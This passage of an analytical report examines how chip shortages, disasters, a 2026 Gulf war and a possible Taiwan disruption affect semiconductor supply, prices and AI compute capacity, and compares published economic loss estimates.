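This shortage began with a mistaken forecast of demand. In the spring of 2020 carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders, while people working from home bought more computers. Foundries gave the freed capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered later that year, carmakers had to wait behind other customers, and in early 2021 the Texas freeze and the Naka fire cut the supply of car chips further. The US Commerce Department found in a survey that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days in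 2019 to less than five in 2021. AlixPartners, a consulting firm, estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage.

Lead times, the wait between order and delivery, roughly doubled from about 13 weeks to more than 26. A longer wait increases orders even if nobody needs more chips, because a buyer has to order further ahead:

open orders = weekly use × lead time in weeks

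When the lead time rises from 13 weeks to 26, a company that uses 1,000 chips a week has to increase the number it has on order from 13,000 to 26,000. The supplier can easily mistake the extra 13,000 for new demand. Its queue then gets longer, and other buyers order extra chips too. Some buyers have also ordered the same chips from two distributors, planning to cancel one order later.

Around the turn of 2022, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2022) still rated car chips and DRAM as in shortage and the overall market as tight. Within a year, weaker sales of PCs and phones had turned the memory shortage into a glut, although some car chips stayed scarce into 2023. Buyers had made similar mistakes after the Thai floods. In CRN's *Supply Chain In Crisis*, an executive at a computer builder recalls that his company reacted late and then corrected late, and that buyers ended up with too much stock.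 After a disaster in Taiwan, the backlog of orders for AI chips would likewise be a poor measure of how many chips developers could use.

Carmakers also found it easier to work around missing chips when they controlled the design of their electronics. Tesla, which writes much of its own software, told shareholders in July 2021 that its engineers were developing and testing 19 new versions of its controllers in response to the shortage. Carmakers that bought finished control units from suppliers had less freedom to redesign them, and some sold cars without features such as heated seats.

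### Why average chip prices barely moved after disasters

Prices doubled or tripled in the best-known cases, but not in the wider record. At the market researcher TechInsights, Hutcheson, in *Taiwan’s Earthquake*, lined up past disasters so that each one happened in month zero, then compared price changes in that month with what was normal for the time of year:

d = g − ḡ

Here g is the change in chip prices from the previous month, and ḡ is the average change for the same calendar month over five years. If prices usually fall 1% in March but rise 1% in a March when an earthquake strikes, d is 2 percentage points. Subtracting the average keeps ordinary seasonal swings from looking like effects of the disaster.

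On this measure, prices rose an average of 2.2% in the month of a disaster. The changes ranged from a 1.0% fall after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California to an 11% rise after the Japanese earthquake of March 2011. Over the following twelve months, the average rise was 0.6%, and prices were steadier than in the twelve months before the disaster. Hutcheson thinks buyers had become willing to hold more inventory. If the 0.6% is a monthly figure, as the method suggests, it would compound to about 7% over a year.

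Price increases in the famous cases differ from the average partly because the two are based on different prices. News reports tend to quote spot prices, which buyers pay for small, immediate purchases, whereas large customers mostly buy under contract. Four days after the 2011 earthquake, spot prices had risen by up to 10% for flash memory and 7% for DRAM, but IHS iSuppli expected contract prices to hold steady, according to *Japan Disaster Will Lead to Component Supply, Pricing Issues* (Burt, 2011). If buyers get a tenth of their memory on the spot market and spot prices double while contract prices stay the same, the average price rises by only 10%. An average for all chips rises even less, since a fire at a memory plant has little effect on the price of a power switch.

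Inventories delay a shortage's effect on prices and can hide it. When the earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the supply chain had about two weeks of surplus chips. Analysts therefore expected shortages to start only in late March or April, and a measure centred on the month of the earthquake would miss part of them. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, American export prices for chips eventually fell in 2011 because inventories were high, and the Thai floods only made the decline smaller.

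The size of the loss probably matters most. Chipmakers have lost only a few days of output in many earthquakes, and Hutcheson found no measurable impact from the one that struck Taiwan in April 2024. People remember the Thai floods and the Sumitomo explosion because they were unusual. Hutcheson's average is a good guide to what the next moderate earthquake will do to chip prices, but it doesn't apply to a loss of most leading-edge production, because none of the cases behind it involved one. If a third of the supply of one component disappeared for a quarter, the 29% rise in hard-drive prices would be a better starting point.

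Even an accurate price forecast would leave out much of the harm from a shortage. Ericsson's main problem in 2000 was that it could not get the chips at any price. Nvidia and TSMC also sell largely through negotiated orders, and in a severe shortage they might ration supply instead of raising prices until demand fell to match it. A forecaster of AI progress would learn more from the number of chips delivered than from their price.

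### What decides whether buyers can switch

Three conditions account for most of the difference between these cases. A standard part is easy to replace, but only if another supplier has spare capacity. If the part isn't standard, buyers also need enough stock to last while they redesign and test their products. The table shows how each case, and AI chips, compare on these conditions. The switching times are rough estimates.

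| Missing item | Would another supplier's version fit? | Spare capacity elsewhere | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip resin, 1993 | Usually, after testing | Yes | Weeks to months |
| Neon, 2022 | Yes, if pure enough | Some, and recycling helped | Weeks to months |
| Hard drives, 2011 | Usually | Little | Days |
| Phone chips, 2000 | Often only after redesign | Some, until Nokia took it | Weeks to months |
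| Car chips, 2020–2023 | Seldom without redesign | Little | Months to years |
| AI chips from TSMC | Not without redesign | Little | A year or more |

AI chips are hard to move to another foundry quickly because engineers lay out each chip according to one foundry's rules for the size and spacing of transistors and wires. Another foundry's rules differ, even if its process carries the same label, such as 3 nanometres. Moving a design means redoing the layout, making new masks (the plates that carry the patterns), testing samples and correcting errors, and then waiting months for the first production wafers. Companies can do this work in advance if they pay for a second layout, as Apple did when it had both Samsung and TSMC make the main processor for its 2015 iPhones. A company that starts after a disaster has to complete all these steps before it gets chips from the new foundry.

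AI developers could try what Nokia did and switch to a different chip, moving work from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs or AMD's processors, usually after weeks or months of adapting software. Switching would help if one designer ran into trouble, but it would hardly help if TSMC stopped production, because TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. Counting chip brands therefore overstates the number of independent sources of compute.

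Memory is more standardised, but buyers still can't freely swap one supplier's product for another's. Samsung spent more than a year getting one generation of its high-bandwidth memory approved for Nvidia's leading processors, although SK Hynix and Micron were already supplying the same type. A server also needs all its other parts. An executive at another computer builder told CRN that a missing hard-drive rail or adapter plug is enough to stop a server from shipping.

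Backblaze's use of external drives has a rough equivalent in gaming graphics cards, which share much of their design with Nvidia's AI chips. These cards could handle some of the work of running smaller models, but they have less memory and slower connections to one another, so they are poorly suited to the largest training runs. Nvidia's licence terms also restrict their use in data centres. New cards need working foundries too, so after a complete halt in chip production, only cards already sold or in warehouses would help.

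Substitution should work much better in a partial loss. TSMC uses its most advanced lines for phone and PC processors as well as AI chips, and AI companies can outbid other customers for that capacity, much as data centres kept getting hard drives in 2011 while supplies for desktop PCs ran short. AI demand already affects other buyers. *Ericsson second-quarter profit tops expectations, warns on AI costs* (Mukherjee, Reuters) reports that Ericsson warned in July 2026 of rising component costs linked to AI demand. If an earthquake cut TSMC's output of advanced wafers by a fifth, phone makers might bear most of the loss, provided packaging lines and memory plants could keep up with the shift towards AI chips.

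Even if chip production stopped completely, AI developers could keep using the chips they had already installed, whereas Ericsson needed new chips for every phone it sold.

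## The 2026 Gulf war: data centres hit and chip inputs cut off

A war can also destroy computers that are already installed. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and within days Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centres. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. That disrupted about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium, both of which chip factories in Asia rely on. The war was forecasters' first chance to study a military attack on large commercial data centres. It was also a larger test than the 2022 neon shortage of how chipmakers respond when fighting cuts off a gas they need.

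### Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain

Strikes on sites run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, began on 1 March. The next day, AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg Law, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company expected a "prolonged" recovery. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the facilities suffered structural damage, power failures and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. By late on 3 March, though, AWS was describing progress with repairs in the UAE.

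AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, each a group of data centres with its own buildings and power. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) found that the strikes had taken out two of the UAE's three zones and impaired one in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. That month, AWS told customers to expect several more months of repairs.

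On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore the computing resources or data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones. Engineers were still working on the other two UAE zones, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS had reported progress in the first week of the outage, but six months later some of the losses were permanent. By contrast, early estimates after the factory accidents were mostly wrong by only weeks or months. A forecaster would do better to count a badly damaged data centre in an active war zone as lost until it is running again.

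The strikes disrupted daily life in the UAE. Christian lists outages at three large banks, two payment platforms and Careem, an app for taxis and food delivery. Few people elsewhere noticed. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most AWS customers restored their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

The loss had little effect on Amazon as a whole. AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending for the year. AWS has 39 regions, so the two damaged ones would make up about 5% of its capacity if all regions were the same size. They opened in 2019 and 2022 and were probably much smaller than the older American regions.

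The loss mattered even less to AI. Epoch AI describes the Amazon sites, and an Oracle site that Iran also attacked, as non-AI data centres, meaning ordinary cloud facilities without large clusters of AI chips. They held a negligible share of the world's AI compute, so their loss should not noticeably slow AI development. The attacks are evidence of how badly a data centre can be damaged and how long repairs take, but not of how losing a major AI site would affect AI research.

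### Why backup across nearby sites failed

A customer can protect a service from a fire or a power cut by running it in several zones of one region. If one zone fails, the others take over, usually without users noticing. The zones have to be close together because they constantly exchange updates to keep their copies identical. All the zones in an AWS region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to Chan. Light in optical fibre covers that distance and back in about a thousandth of a second. The round trip from the UAE to Frankfurt takes nearly fifty times as long, which would slow every transaction that had to wait for the distant copy.

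The arrangement protects customers well if zones fail for unrelated reasons. It protects them poorly against an event that strikes a whole region. Suppose that each of three zones has a chance p of being out of action, independently of the others, and that there is also a chance w of a war that disables at least two of them. The chance of losing two or more zones is then

P = w + (1 − w)(3p² − 2p³)

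With p at 1% and no risk of war, P is about 0.03%. If w is also 1%, P rises to about 1.03%, nearly 35 times as high, and adding more zones in the same area would hardly reduce it. These numbers are made up, but they show why a system can be very reliable for years and then fail completely. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS said the damage in Bahrain was more than its multi-zone services could withstand.

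Copies in another country would have saved the data, but AWS leaves remote backups to its customers, and some had none. Banks, hospitals and government agencies are often legally required to keep their data inside the country. Christian expects that governments may have to relax these laws and that companies will pay more for backup in distant regions.

An attack on an AI data centre need not destroy the model, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another continent. The lost computing capacity would be harder to replace. AWS customers found the small amount of ordinary capacity they needed elsewhere, but capacity for AI is much scarcer. Justin Copie, who runs a company that partners with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce it is. A large training run also needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually at one site.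 A developer that lost such a site could probably resume the run only by displacing other work at another site.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Qatar exports LNG from a complex at Ras Laffan, where it also separates helium from the natural gas, and both have to leave by ship through the strait. By early April gas prices had risen by about 70% in Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI, while American prices stayed flat. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity, so it could not export more when foreign prices rose. The price rise therefore had little effect on American data centres.

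Iranian attacks in March also damaged helium production at Ras Laffan, leading a major supplier to announce that it could no longer fulfil its helium contracts, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. Because of the damage, production could not restart immediately even if the strait reopened.

After a ceasefire on 8 April, no empty Qatari LNG tanker returned until June, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Brings Empty LNG Ship Back for First Time Since War Began* (2026). After an attack on another tanker on 7 July, Qatar sent no more LNG through the Strait of Hormuz until the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). Ship trackers detected no Qatari LNG passing through in August, though some tankers may have sailed with their transponders off; traffic picked up again in September, as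 MarineLink reported in *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026).

By early November Qatar was loading LNG at about half its pre-war rate, and European gas still cost more than twice as much as before the war, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). President Trump had just said that further strikes on Iran would not be necessary, but attacks on ships in the strait continued.

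Helium became scarcer during the summer. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced that it would raise its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risk to pass quickly. The American government had sold its helium reserve in 2024, so it could no longer use it to ease the shortage.

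On 6 November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still put the missing helium supply at about 30% of the world total. That is Qatar's entire pre-war share, so the figure may overstate the shortfall if some helium was leaving the Gulf again by then.

### Epoch AI's case that chip production would continue

On 10 April, six weeks into the war, Epoch AI published an analysis of how a closure lasting many more months would affect AI. It rated the risk to Asian chip factories as low, although they were critical to AI, because the makers of AI chips could outbid almost anyone for scarce power or gas.

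Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate about 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, so a rise in gas prices feeds into their power prices. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial tariff this would have cost about $3 billion, which Epoch AI puts at under 3% of the company's revenue. (TSMC's reported revenue that year was about $90 billion, which makes the share slightly over 3%. The argument works equally well with either figure.) If electricity takes a share s of revenue and the company keeps a share m as operating profit, then the power price can rise to k times its old level before the profit disappears:

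k = 1 + m/s

With m at 50% and s at 3%, k is nearly 18, assuming TSMC does not raise its prices, though it almost certainly could. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 after paying its suppliers $10,000, and TSMC's costs are about $5,000. Even a large increase in those costs would leave the chip very profitable. A 70% rise in the price of gas was far too small to stop production, and so would have been the near-quadrupling of European gas prices that the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies thought a year-long closure might cause.

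In a severe shortage, the Taiwanese and South Korean governments might ration electricity rather than let prices allocate it. Taiwan's tariffs already favour households over industry. Epoch AI expected chip factories to be the last industrial customers to lose power. It also thought the American government might step in to make sure Taiwan got enough gas, because the United States depends heavily on Taiwanese chips.

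The same logic applied to helium, which cools wafers during manufacturing and provides an atmosphere that does not react with them. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, and could outbid less profitable users for more of the rest. Epoch AI was less sure about helium because it knew less about that market. South Korea said at the time that its reserves would last through June.

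Finished data centres outside the Gulf also seemed safe. Electricity for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, whereas renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. An owner who has already paid for the chip would therefore keep it running even if power became several times more expensive. Epoch AI was more worried about planned but unbuilt data centres in Europe and Asia, where a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could lead companies to cancel some projects.

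### What happened to chip output

On 16 April, in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief said that the company had several helium suppliers and a safety stock, and that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG to last through at least May. The company expected prices for some chemicals and gases to rise but could not yet say by how much. It forecast that its 2026 revenue would grow by more than 30% in dollar terms.

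Six months later, TSMC's forecast for its 2026 revenue growth in dollars had risen to about 44%, as 金融界 reported in *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion, up 41% on the year before, and a company forecast of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter. Sales for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose about 45% in dollars between the first and third quarters, from 61% of revenue to 68%.

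Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, because a shortage can raise prices faster than it cuts production. After the Thai floods, Western Digital's margins rose even though it shipped far fewer drives. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, and its operating margin reached 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). No memory maker could have quadrupled its production in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. BlackRock portfolio managers quoted by Axios attribute the rise in chip prices to growing demand, not lost supply. That fits SK Hynix's expectation that memory will stay scarce through 2030, long after anyone expects the strait to be closed.

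TSMC's results are better evidence. Higher wafer prices and a shift towards more advanced chips explain part of its growth, but probably not all of the 45% rise in high-performance computing sales in two quarters. During the war, the company also increased 2-nanometre production and raised its capital budget from at most $56 billion to at least $60 billion. C.C. Wei said in October that demand still far exceeded supply (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Executives attributed the pressure on margins to the 2-nanometre process and overseas factories. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, almost the same as the 66.2% in the first, so any rise in gas and helium costs was too small to stand out.

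Other chipmakers also kept producing. Ten weeks into the war, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes less advanced chips, expected the disruption to cost it about half a percentage point of margin each quarter for the rest of 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix had reported limited helium stocks, but neither appeared to have run short. A chemist who spoke to Marketplace in November had not heard of any chip plant closing. The closest thing to a shortage in Marketplace's report was at Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, where one of three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Smaller factories may have made cuts that went unreported, but a stoppage at a leading factory would have been hard to hide.

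Some people in the industry had expected worse. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck in June, according to Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*. Taiwan had seemed especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. But buyers replaced a dominant supplier within about four months. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from anywhere else, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

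Recycling gave them time to do it. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. If a factory uses u units of helium a day, recovers a share r, and has S units in store, its stock lasts

T = S / (u × (1 − r)) days

A stock that would last 30 days without recycling would last 150 days with 80% recovery and 300 days with 90%. The size of TSMC's stock isn't public, but even a modest one could have covered the months it took to arrange American supplies.

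Epoch AI's forecast for chip production was therefore right, at least through the first eight months of the war. But growth was so fast that if helium or power problems had cut TSMC's output by 1%, nobody outside the company could have seen it in the published figures.

The outcome was also partly due to luck. Helium had been in surplus as recently as 2025, according to Axios, and North America produced more of it than Qatar did. Two-thirds of the world's helium and four-fifths of its LNG were still available to anyone who could pay, and no leading-edge chip factory was attacked. A blockade of Taiwan, by contrast, could stop gas from reaching the island no matter how much buyers offered. The Gulf war should make forecasters less worried about partial shortages of cheap inputs, but it gives them little reason to change their estimates of what a war over Taiwan would do.

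### Gulf data centres and Gulf money

Before the war, Gulf governments and American companies were planning far larger AI sites than the ones Iran hit. The best known is Stargate UAE, which was under construction for OpenAI in April. The plan was for more than a gigawatt of power at first and five gigawatts eventually. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy it. Epoch AI thought investors' fear of future wars was more likely to cause cancellations than direct damage was, and rated the risk to Gulf data centres as medium to high.

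AWS says it remains committed to both countries and is replacing equipment in the UAE. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground would raise construction costs in a country where, as Epoch AI notes, energy is already more expensive than in the United States and skilled workers are scarce.

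The world's total AI compute would probably not be much lower if the Gulf projects failed. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, and developers could put much of that capacity elsewhere. Amazon, for example, announced another $6 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana weeks before it gave up on restoring its operations in Bahrain. Moving a project takes time, though, and requires a site with a grid connection, so developers could not immediately replace a gigawatt cancelled in the UAE with one in America.

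Epoch AI thought that losing Gulf money could matter more than losing Gulf sites. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and Gulf investments in AI reportedly total about $300 billion. Most of this money comes from oil. About 20 million barrels a day went through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, while the pipelines that bypass it were carrying just over 5 million in April. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies, but the war was then less than two weeks old, and it was still going on in November.

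Even so, Gulf investment is small compared with the industry's total spending. Epoch AI estimates that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, and expects worldwide capital spending on AI to pass $1 trillion a year soon. If $50 billion a year of Gulf money disappeared and nobody replaced it, that total would fall by 5%. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would be less affected, because they can pay for data centres out of their own profits. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on outside investors, and in April both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which could raise many billions of dollars from the Gulf. A long interruption in Gulf funding would probably affect which companies can buy new chips more than how many chips TSMC sells.

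## Estimates of losing Taiwan's chip output and replacing it

The Gulf war never stopped Taiwan's fabs, so the effects of losing them can still only be estimated. Economists put the first-year cost to the world at about $2 trillion to more than $10 trillion, and guesses at how long it would take to replace the island's output range from 20 months to 15 years. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different events and include different losses.

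### What could stop the supply

How long a disruption lasts depends mainly on whether the chipmaking machines survive, whether the fabs have staff, power and supplies, and whether chips can leave Taiwan.

| Event | Machines | Staff | Power and supplies | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major earthquake | Damaged near the epicentre | Available | Interrupted for days or weeks | Open |
| Quarantine | Intact | Available | Delayed | Delayed |
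| Full blockade | Intact | Available | Stop as reserves run out | Stopped |
| Energy cutoff | Intact | Available | Power stations run out of fuel | Open, but with little to ship |
| Invasion that destroys fabs | Destroyed | Scattered | Cut off | Stopped |
| Invasion that leaves fabs standing | Intact, perhaps disabled | Gone or unwilling to work | Cut off | Under Chinese control |

A single earthquake would probably not wreck all of TSMC's advanced fabs, because they are spread along about 250 kilometres of Taiwan's west coast, from Hsinchu to Kaohsiung. But production of each generation of chips is more concentrated, and most 3-nanometre chips are made at Fab 18 in Tainan. A violent earthquake there might stop most 3-nanometre production for months while the fabs at Hsinchu kept running. The 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped production at the Naka chip fab for months.

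In a quarantine, Chinese ships would inspect or turn back some vessels, perhaps presenting this as customs enforcement. A report by the research firm Rhodium Group and the German Marshall Fund describes a quarantine that lasts several weeks and ends after American warships escort merchant ships through. Chips are small and valuable enough to travel by air, so a quarantine that covered only ships would delay fuel and chemicals more than chips.

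The size of the loss would also depend on how Taiwan responded. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that the research institute RAND ran with American officials and company representatives. In one scenario, Taiwan accepted unification and its fabs kept producing, but under Beijing's control. In the other, Taiwan resisted and the supply of the most advanced chips almost vanished. The organisers ruled out military action, and the participants found no good alternative. Most participants had not realised how long new fabs take to build.

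A full blockade would stop nearly all traffic. Bloomberg Economics (2026) assumes the blockade lasts a year, to make its scenarios comparable, but expects a real one to end much sooner. If the fabs had been idle for lack of supplies, exports could take months to resume after the blockade ended.

An invasion could damage Taiwan's fabs even if nobody aimed at them, because many military targets are close to industrial sites. Some American writers have proposed destroying the fabs deliberately. According to Hunter (2023), *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*, a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal suggested this as a way to deter China, and an article in the next issue opposed it.

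Fabs that survived an invasion would probably not run for long. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an attack would make the company's factories "non-operable" because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The historian Chris Miller told Hunter much the same. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, adds that ASML can reportedly switch off its EUV machines remotely, and that American officials have considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. During the first year, losing access to intact fabs would be nearly as bad for AI developers outside China as losing the fabs themselves. Later, if a settlement brought back engineers and supplies, intact fabs could restart within months, whereas destroyed ones would need new buildings and machines.

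### Gelsinger's warning about Taiwan's energy

Taiwan imported 88% of its energy and had reserves of about 40 days of coal and 10 days of natural gas, according to a 2024 editorial in the Taipei Times. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until December 2024, warned on the *All-In* podcast that a blackout caused by cutting off these imports would hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression did (TechNews, *Pat Gelsinger 持續示警晶片對台灣依賴風險，還指英特爾該讓有技術背景者領導*, 2026). He estimated that a stopped fab would take about 90 days or more to return to normal (何, *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險 經濟部：半導體供應鏈具高度韌性*, 2026).

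Taiwan's economics ministry replied that the island's chip supply chain had never been completely interrupted, and that Taiwanese companies had sped up deliveries during past global shortages, according to 中央社's *駁季辛格示警 經濟部：台灣能源及供應鏈韌性高* (2026). It also pointed to how quickly the fabs had recovered after major earthquakes.

Those recoveries are weak evidence of how TSMC would fare in a long energy cutoff, because no earthquake has deprived its leading fabs of electricity for weeks. The ministry was also more cautious in practice than in its reply. About a week later, it brought forward its planning for winter oil and gas supplies because the Middle East conflict had spread to the Red Sea, although supplies were stable at the time (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

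Gelsinger's 90-day estimate is longer than TSMC's recovery in 1999 or Samsung's in Texas in 2021. But those fabs were without power for days, and a fab without power for months could need more cleaning and repair. If it needed the full 90 days before starting new wafers, and the wafers took another 12 weeks to process, its first new chips would appear nearly six months after power returned.

Rationing could postpone the shutdown. If the government cut total coal use by 60%, 40 days of coal would last 100 days. TSMC uses only about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, so power stations could keep its fabs running for some time, but the government would have to favour them over homes and other businesses, possibly while a blockade prevented the chips from being exported. Fabs also need imported chemicals and spare parts, which could run out before the fuel.

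### What the economic estimates measure

Bloomberg Economics' February 2026 report updates an estimate from January 2024, which appeared in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* totals the business a blockade would put at risk. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a Sydney research group, published a blockade estimate in its 2023 Global Peace Index, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and its website Vision of Humanity also gives a figure for war. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* revealed in early 2026 the contents of a confidential 2022 study by the consulting firm McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association.

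| Source | Event | Estimated cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | US–China war over Taiwan | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output | GDP lost in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Year-long blockade | 5.3% of world output, or about $5.9 trillion | GDP lost in the first year |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | Over $2 trillion | Trade and revenue at risk, at a yearly rate |
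| Institute for Economics and Peace, 2023 (Taipei Times) | Blockade | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output | GDP lost in the first year |
| Institute for Economics and Peace (Vision of Humanity) | War | $10 trillion | Loss to the world economy; no method given |
| McKinsey, 2022 (Mickle) | Loss of Taiwan's chips | US $2.5 trillion (11%), China $2.8 trillion (16%) | Lost national output |

Bloomberg Economics' model starts with the loss of Taiwan's chip output, which would remove 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of the supply of less advanced ones. The model then cuts the output of industries that use chips by about the same proportions, 60% for products such as smartphones and 30% for cars and home electronics. Finally, it calculates the losses to these industries' suppliers and adds the effects of tariffs and falling financial markets.

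Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output. If their output fell by 30% to 60%, world output would fall directly by 1.6% to 3.2%. The estimated loss from a blockade is, by coincidence, also 5.3% of world output, so the rest of that estimate has to come from effects on other industries, trade and finance.

The war scenario is worse than a blockade mainly because it disrupts more than Taiwan's chip supply. It assumes that China stops exporting chips, that trade between China and the United States ends, and that fighting disrupts ports in Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia. Outside China, production falls 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other sectors that use chips. Nearly half of the $10.6 trillion is the difference between this scenario and a blockade, so the whole sum does not measure the value of Taiwan's chips alone.

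Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the global loss fell only slightly between the two versions, from 10.2% to 9.6% of output, but its estimate of China's loss fell from 16.7% to 11%. A likely reason is that in the new version, Chinese factories keep the chips China no longer exports. The AI boom barely affects either estimate, because the first uses 2018 trade data and the second uses 2022 data. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that a collapse in AI investment could increase the losses.

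Rhodium Group's figure is lower partly because it leaves out knock-on effects. It combines $1.6 trillion of company revenue at risk, $565 billion of other trade with Taiwan and $270 billion of trade with China. The revenue estimate assumes that each industry would lose sales in proportion to the share of its chips that came from TSMC. Revenue is a broader measure than GDP, because a phone maker's revenue includes what it pays other companies for screens and batteries, while GDP counts only the value the phone maker adds. Rhodium Group calls its total a minimum and explicitly does not present it as a GDP loss.

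The Institute for Economics and Peace and Bloomberg Economics both estimate GDP losses, but they disagree about which economies would bear them. The institute estimates that a blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40%, compared with 12.5% in Bloomberg's model, and that China and Taiwan would bear almost 60% of the global loss. In Bloomberg's model, much more of the loss falls on countries that buy chips. The institute's $10 trillion estimate for a war is close to Bloomberg's, but it can't count as independent confirmation because its method is unpublished.

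McKinsey's study estimates that the chip shortage alone would cut US output by 11%, more than the 6.6% loss Bloomberg Economics expects from a war. The study's assumptions are not public. The association commissioned it in 2022, while seeking federal subsidies for chip factories, so it had an interest in a high estimate, though it kept the results confidential.

Gelsinger's comparison with the Great Depression looks too strong for a blockade. World output fell by an estimated 15% between 1929 and 1932, about three times as much as in Bloomberg's blockade scenario. Bloomberg's estimated loss exceeds 15% only if a war halts production in every industry that depends on chips.

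The estimates also differ on timing. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, while McKinsey found that many large American technology companies could operate for several months. *Scared Strait*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that financial markets would react before damage to production appeared. AI companies that rely on outside investors could therefore lose funding for data centres while chips ordered earlier were still arriving.

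### Why a missing chip can cost far more than its price

The American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025) cites a US International Trade Commission working paper estimating that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. A shortage would hurt carmakers more than that price increase, because they could not finish their cars without the chips.

Suppose a factory makes 100 cars a month, each worth $40,000 and containing one $10 chip, so it spends $1,000 a month on chips. Then the supply of chips falls by 20%. According to Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, a small loss of productivity in making an input costs the economy roughly that percentage of what it spends on the input, or $200 a month here. But this assumes that someone replaces the missing chips at a higher cost. If no one can, the factory builds 20 fewer cars a month and loses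 $800,000 of production, 4,000 times as much.

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, develop a model that covers both cases. If a share x of an input disappears, then

long-run loss ≈ x × spending on the input

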